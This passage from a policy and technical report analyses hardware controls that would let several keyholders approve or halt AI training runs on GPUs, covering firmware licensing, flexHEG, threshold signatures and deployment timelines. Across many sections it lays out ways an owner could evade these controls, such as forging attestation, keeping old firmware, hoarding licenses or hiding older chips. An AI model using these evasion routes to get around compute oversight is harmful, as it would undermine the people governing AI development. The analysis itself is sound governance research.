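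With these logs, three keyholders could approve a run up to a stated total, and the interlocks could stop passing data when the log reached that total. This depends on an accurate local count in step 2, which the interlock could take from the accelerator's performance counters, its programs or its power use. Ansari points out that Nvidia designed the existing counters for debugging and that firmware can access them. If Nvidia made every GPU report half its true count, the logged total would also be half the true total.

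### Who may change the rules

The rules will need to change as AI does, so whoever controls the guarantee processor's firmware controls the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne include a short program that accepts an update when m of n listed signers approve it. The program hashes the new firmware and counts the valid signatures, ignoring repeat signatures and anyone not on the list. Setting m to three and n to five applies the keyholders' rule to firmware. The program could also require more signatures for a complete replacement than for a small change to a limit.

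*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a stricter arrangement for states. Every state on an approval list would have to sign each new version. Versions would expire, for example after three months, and a chip would lock unless its owner had installed another. If the states could not agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one, so that a single refusal would not lock everyone's chips.

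They expect major powers to insist on a veto over new rules, because other states could otherwise vote to slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses. But a veto would also let the government least worried about a danger block a rule against it.

If the five keyholders adopted this arrangement, any three of them could stop every chip by refusing an extension. New rules could also take effect too late, because the company could stay on the old version for up to three months, long enough to finish a 90-day training run.

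### Prototypes, money and lead times

Private donors provided much of the early money for flexHEG. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round devoted to it, funded by Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute. The fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) refers applicants to the RAND and CNAS reports for examples.

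Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. This could help check what a developer reports about a job, but a power meter cannot stop the job. They also mention software from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab that uses attestation to record how a developer trained a model.

To get from there to a working system, Petrie and Aarne propose a program costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them and fitting them to real accelerators. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a three-year program of about $30 million to build a mature prototype, which industry would then turn into a product. IFP thinks companies are unlikely to do this alone, because none has the right combination of skills, resources and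 incentives.

| Design | What has to change | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing in firmware | Firmware | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version, up to a year to deploy |
| Licensing built into new hardware, such as embedded off-switches | The accelerator | 2–4 years until the first chips |
| FlexHEG added to existing accelerators | The network card or another part, plus an enclosure | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
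| FlexHEG built into new accelerators | The accelerator | 3.7–7.9 years until they displace older chips in frontier AI development |

These estimates come mostly from people who want the designs built, and they assume that someone starts work. Petrie estimated in 2024 that licensing firmware could be in use by 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still rated off-switches and on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the grade for plausible mechanisms that lack working prototypes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise concludes that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware. Politics has probably delayed the firmware version more than engineering has, since Nvidia opposes kill switches and has little reason to build one unless a law requires it.

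Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data center construction. That now looks unrealistic. Based on their estimate for built-in hardware, the changeover would come between 2030 and 2034 if a chip maker started at the end of 2026.

### Privacy, sabotage and stolen keys

A guarantee processor would have access to a developer's code, data and model weights. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) therefore requires, among other things, that it have no covert surveillance channels. The processor would release only a signed result, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and developers could check the published design to confirm that it releases nothing else.

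Off-switches have a smaller privacy problem. Petrie acknowledges that each license renewal sends about 10 kilobytes of nonces out of the chip, which could worry the operator of an isolated data center because random-looking numbers can hide stolen data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licenses over a link that carries data only inward, but that cannot work for a chip that has to send out a nonce first.

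Supporters have also become less optimistic about what local checks can replace. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) argued that these checks would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. Aarne and Petrie now call for a registry of chip factories, data centers and relevant chips and expect intelligence agencies to look for violations.

A saboteur could permanently disable every off-switch chip by destroying all copies of the signing keys. Backups make this harder but create more places from which the keys could be stolen. With flexHEG, a saboteur could try to trigger the enclosures' self-destruction. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping that mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. An intruder could still trigger it with a drill, but could ruin an ordinary GPU the same way.

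Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs of states could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then cheat alone, but either could sabotage the chips by making its processor produce wrong outputs, which would lock them.

Seizing the update keys would be worse than any of these. Under Petrie and Aarne's scheme, an update can change who may sign future updates, so anyone with three of the five keys could permanently remove the other two keyholders. A government might do this legally. In the 1,024-GPU case, the company, its national regulator and perhaps the independent auditor are in the same country, whose government could order all three to sign. The keyholders could reduce this risk by choosing an auditor from another country.

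Aarne and Petrie consider limits that no update could remove, such as a guarantee that small clusters may always compute freely. Such limits would protect ordinary users even if someone captured the keys. But if the permanent part had a security flaw, nobody could force owners to fix it.

Chips already in use are a problem for every design that needs a new accelerator. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. At that pace, today's chips would make up only about 5% of the total after 3.7 years, though chips sold before the new design was ready would also lack the lock. The old chips would keep working, so the company could continue training on its 1,024 H100s, and the keyholders would have to rely on registries and inspections to find out.

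## How far current chips are from multi-keyholder authorization

The company's 1,024 H100s will stay in use for years, regardless of what locks later chips have. The table scores Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs against the six requirements for multi-keyholder authorization. The scores are judgments, since nobody has tested the GPUs for this purpose. An asterisk marks a reason based on inference. The last column names an existing product that does something similar.

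| Requirement | Score | Reason | Closest existing product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unique identity | Present | Nvidia burns a key into each GPU and certifies it | The GPUs themselves |
| 2. Checking code that the owner cannot replace | Partly present | Only Nvidia-signed firmware runs, but the owner can probably keep an old version* | Nvidia's Jetson computers, with a minimum version in fuses |
| 3. Refusal by default | Absent | The GPU computes without anyone's approval | Intel On Demand, for a few helper circuits |
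| 4. Several independent signers | Absent | Nvidia's signature is enough | Caliptra, with two signers |
| 5. Approvals that expire and name a device and a job | Absent | The GPU has no approvals to check | IBM mainframes for expiry, Intel On Demand for the device, none for the job |
| 6. Resistance to an owner who holds the hardware | Partly present | Nvidia lists defenses against voltage attacks but excludes attacks that open the package | IBM's sealed security modules |

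Google's TPUs and the other chips that cloud companies design for themselves do worse on the second requirement, because the company that owns the chips presumably also signs their firmware. There is too little public evidence to score them on the sixth requirement.

Nearly every piece needed for multi-keyholder authorization exists in some product, but no accelerator combines them. Ansari reasonably calls multiparty control "speculative", even though much of the engineering is familiar. Each of the three systems below would come closer to it than the one before. Nobody has built any of them, so what would happen in each case is inferred from the published designs.

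### Today's parts: a shared key to a model

Suppose a developer lends the company an encrypted model, and any three of the five keyholders can release the key. The usual method for this is Shamir's secret sharing. As *TeeDAO* (2026) explains, it splits a secret so that a set number of shares can rebuild it, while fewer shares reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is the number 7. Someone picks a random parabola whose height at zero is 7, such as 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives the five keyholders its heights at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points determine a parabola, so any three keyholders can calculate the height at zero. The first three would compute 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two keyholders can't recover the secret, because a parabola can pass through their two points and have any height at zero. Real schemes use very large numbers and keep only the remainder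 after dividing by a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

An approved run would go like this:

1. The company starts 128 confidential virtual machines, each with eight GPUs.
2. Three keyholders each send every virtual machine a nonce of their own and get back reports from its CPU and GPUs. They receive 3,072 GPU reports between them.
3. Each keyholder checks the reports and decides separately whether to approve the job.
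4. The three send their shares over encrypted connections, which takes 384 deliveries. Each virtual machine combines three shares into the key and decrypts the model.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* describes a similar system for two parties, in which a model's owner and its user each send their own challenge and check the machine independently. The data that the CPU signs for each party includes that party's role and an identifier for the workload. The keyholders could use the same fields to tie their approval to a particular run.

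If three keyholders refuse, the other two have only two shares, and the model stays unreadable. The GPUs are free for other work.

If the company turns confidential mode off before asking for approval, the check fails and no shares arrive. If it turns the mode off afterward, the GPUs must reset, which erases the decrypted model. Either way, the GPUs can then run any other job at full speed. An inspector with a power meter would probably not notice the change. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode does not raise a GPU's energy use and sometimes lowers it slightly.

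A company that trains a new model from random starting weights needs no shares. It can go ahead even if all five keyholders object.

An attack on the CPU such as TEE.fail defeats the system even for the borrowed model, and the company has to forge the report of only one of the 128 servers. Splitting the key does not help, because all three keyholders check the same forged report and the company's server then assembles the whole key. *TeeDAO* spreads trust across TEEs from several makers, which could protect the keyholders' own computers from a flaw in one maker's product, but not the server that assembles the key.

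In principle, a group of computers can work on shares of a model without assembling it. Each computer can do additions alone, but every multiplication takes several rounds of messages. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplications, so this method looks infeasible at the scale of 1,024 GPUs.

Newer hardware would simplify approval. With the rack-wide protection NVIDIA advertises for Vera Rubin, the keyholders would have to check 15 racks instead of 128 servers. The CC Summit (2026) program also lists a June talk on NVIDIA's "multi-node solution".

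### Firmware that demands a license

Now suppose Nvidia signs firmware that includes the license check Petrie designed, and all 1,024 GPUs run it. Three keyholders approve a run by signing a license for each GPU. If they refuse, the GPUs use up their remaining allowance and stop.

This closes three of the gaps. A new model needs licenses, as a borrowed one does. The company also gains nothing by turning off confidential mode or by forging a CPU report, since the GPU does the checking.

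The company might save up licenses to keep operating after a refusal. Petrie proposes that regulators require attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. Tying each license to a fresh nonce from the GPU should make hoarding much harder, but the GPU then loses its remaining allowance whenever the power goes off.

### How several keyholders make one signature

The five keyholders can split the signing key and jointly produce one ordinary signature, so the license check does not have to account for there being five of them. The best-documented method is FROST. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies it in full.

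A Schnorr signature from a single signer works as follows. The signer has a secret s, picks a random number r that it will never use again, and computes

z = r + c × s

Here c is a hash of the message, the public key and a public counterpart of r. The chip can use the public counterparts of r and s to check z without learning r or s.

Suppose the secret is again 7, the first three keyholders hold shares 12, 23 and 40, and the hash c is 5. Each keyholder picks a random number and multiplies its share by its weight from the earlier formula (3, −3 and 1, respectively).

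| Keyholder | Random number | Weighted share | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 4 + 5 × 36 = 184 |
| Second | 9 | −3 × 23 = −69 | 9 − 5 × 69 = −336 |
| Third | 2 | 1 × 40 = 40 | 2 + 5 × 40 = 202 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 50 |

A single signer with the secret 7 and the random number 15 would compute 15 + 5 × 7, which is also 50. The chip receives the same signature in both cases, and nobody had to reconstruct the secret 7. FROST gives each keyholder a second random number, which blocks a known way of forging signatures. It takes two rounds of messages: the keyholders commit to their random numbers in the first and send their contributions in the second.

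Because the chip stores only one public key, the keyholders could change the signing requirement from three of five to four of seven without modifying any GPU. *TeeDAO* describes schemes that replace the shares, and even the members, while the secret stays the same. These schemes depend on people deleting their old shares, because three former keyholders who had kept theirs could still sign.

Setting up the key also requires care. Connolly and colleagues allow a trusted dealer to do it, but the dealer then briefly knows the whole key. They also allow the members to generate the key together, which rival states would presumably insist on.

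FROST's signatures pass standard verification for Ed25519, a common signature type, but not for ECDSA, the type used in Petrie's embedded off-switches. NIST has asked for threshold methods whose output works with existing verification, and its list of proposals includes several for ECDSA and several for ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard. The ML-DSA proposals matter for chips that will be in use for many years, because NIST plans to disallow signatures by 2035 if a quantum computer could forge them.

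### What licensed firmware leaves open

Even if the license key were split among several keyholders, Nvidia could still use the firmware key to sign firmware without the license check, and every H100 would accept it.

Nvidia could use the same mathematics to split its firmware key among the keyholders. The H100 appears to check RSA signatures, and NIST's call covers RSA. If a workable scheme emerges, GPUs already in service would accept jointly signed firmware with no change to the chip. But Nvidia has had the whole key for years, and nobody can prove that it kept no copy.

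Owners could also evade the controls by running old firmware. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that owners raise the chip's minimum firmware version when they install the update, and that the chip attest to the new minimum. Where the law could not compel this, he suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases. These incentives would work on a cloud company that is still growing, but they would be weak against a developer that already has enough GPUs for the run it wants to hide.

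Petrie and Aarne add that each license could specify a minimum firmware version, so that a chip with outdated firmware would stop working at the next renewal. This would work well against flaws found later, but it would not affect a GPU whose firmware predates licensing, because that firmware never checks for a license.

The check may also have weak points. Petrie lists tampering with the wires that carry the meter's readings, using the chip in a way that avoids the check, and disabling the part that halts the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* concludes that researchers still need to learn how owners of current chips could get around throttling.

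### A mandatory check in new silicon

In the third system, the company replaces its H100s with 1,024 new accelerators, each with 1,000 of Petrie's security blocks. The keyholders' joint public key is part of the circuit.

Neither new firmware from Nvidia nor old firmware kept by the company can then remove the check, and the owner has no setting that turns it off. Bench attacks also become much harder. Petrie notes that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse to edit the smallest features of a modern accelerator, and the company would have to make thousands of edits on every chip.

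Several gaps stay open:

- **The job.** A license still grants an amount of computation. Petrie leaves licenses for particular models or approved workloads to future work, so the keyholders would rely on what the company told them about the run.
- **The maker.** Nvidia could build a bypass into the circuit or leave the blocks out of some chips. Petrie's answer is to audit the design and take a sample of finished chips apart.
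- **The keys.** Anyone who steals three shares, or can give orders to three keyholders, still controls the chips.
- **Flaws.** A mistake in the blocks could stop honest owners from using their chips, and no update could repair it.

The three-of-five rule also exempts small jobs from approval, which a company could exploit by pooling many small allowances. Petrie and colleagues suggest exempting a cluster only if its chips can verify that its external connections are too slow for it to work as part of a larger cluster. They also suggest signing popular models as safe, so that most chips that only serve models would not need a license. These exemptions would spare the keyholders many trivial decisions, but they require hardware that can recognize a cluster's layout and workload.

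Older chips also remain in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that governance can work without covering every chip, as long as it covers the new ones, because the ungoverned share then shrinks. That is reasonable for the world's total but less so for this company, which could move its old H100s to an undeclared building and keep using them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the smallest data center that satellites reliably find at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster of 1,024 would need about a tenth of that power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before controls on known chips do.

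### How much traffic the approvals would cause

Ansari lists the delay that approvals would add as an open question. A rough estimate for 1,024 GPUs suggests that neither delay nor traffic would be a serious obstacle.

With FROST and three signers, each license takes 11 messages: a request from the GPU, three commitments, three copies of the text to sign, three contributions and the finished license. With a 128-byte license text and Ed25519 signatures, the messages total about 2 kilobytes, excluding network overhead and full attestation reports.

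| Design | Renewal | Licenses a day | Messages a day | Data a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One license per GPU | Daily | 1,024 | 11,264 | 2 MB |
| One license per GPU | Hourly | 24,576 | 270,336 | 49 MB |
| 1,000 blocks per GPU | Daily | 1.02 million | 11.3 million | 2 GB |
| 1,000 blocks per GPU | Hourly | 24.6 million | 270 million | 49 GB |

Even in the last row, traffic averages only about 4.6 megabits a second, which a home internet connection could carry. Each active keyholder would have to compute about 284 contributions a second, which one ordinary server could probably handle.

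The keyholders could avoid most of this work by signing once for the whole cluster. They would hash the 1,024 requests in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash was left, then sign that hash. Each GPU would receive the signature and the ten hashes that link its own request to the signed hash. Hourly renewal would then take 24 joint signatures a day. The chip would need slightly more complicated checking code.

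Availability is a bigger concern than traffic. Suppose each keyholder's signing computer works 99% of the time, independently of the others. If three of the five keyholders had to sign, about one renewal in 100,000 would fail. A 90-day run with hourly renewal has 2,160 renewals, so the chance of at least one failure would be about 2%. If all five had to sign, about 106 renewals would fail. Daily licenses would give keyholders more time to recover from an outage, but a refusal could then take up to a day to stop the run instead of up to an hour.

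### The missing pieces and their lead times

| Kind | Missing piece | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Joint signing for ECDSA and post-quantum signatures | NIST expects a first report around 2027 |
| Software | A way to describe a training run and check that the chips are doing it | About 24 person-years (Petrie and Aarne) |
| Firmware | A license check on existing GPUs | 3 months for a proof of concept, under a year to deploy (Petrie) |
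| Firmware | A minimum version that the GPU enforces and reports | Part of Petrie's design, with no separate estimate |
| New silicon | A mandatory license check | 2–4 years until the first chips (Petrie) |
| New silicon | A trustworthy count of operations | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years to spread (Ansari) |
| Institutions | Keyholders, rules for refusals and appeals, a register of chips, inspectors | Ansari lists the choice of signers as an open question and gives no date |

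The new chips would also need a seal that shows tampering. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing methods in one to three years, using 2 to 10 person-years of work.

The software dates could slip. NIST planned to have complete proposals due by October 19, 2026, but put off confirming that deadline until after the last preview talks.

Some independent evidence suggests that the firmware estimates are realistic. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes how a large cloud company maintains a network chip it designed. After a serious memory fault, the company had new firmware tested and ready in about five weeks. A typical update once took more than 60 days to reach 90% of its machines, but the company cut this to less than four weeks for the whole fleet. Faults in other makers' network chips typically took around five months to fix. A year for licensing firmware therefore seems plausible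 if both Nvidia and the owner want it, which is a large assumption because the firmware would lock the owner's own GPUs.

The institutions are the hardest part to predict a date for. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four require an authority's approval before training and three include offline licensing in firmware, but only one does both. The US Chip Security Act gives a rough idea of the timescale. Congress had not passed it 19 months after its introduction, although it requires much less than a three-of-five rule and involves only one country.

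Five keyholder organizations could set up joint key release for a borrowed model now, using existing chips and without Nvidia's permission. This would show whether they can agree on what to approve and respond in time.
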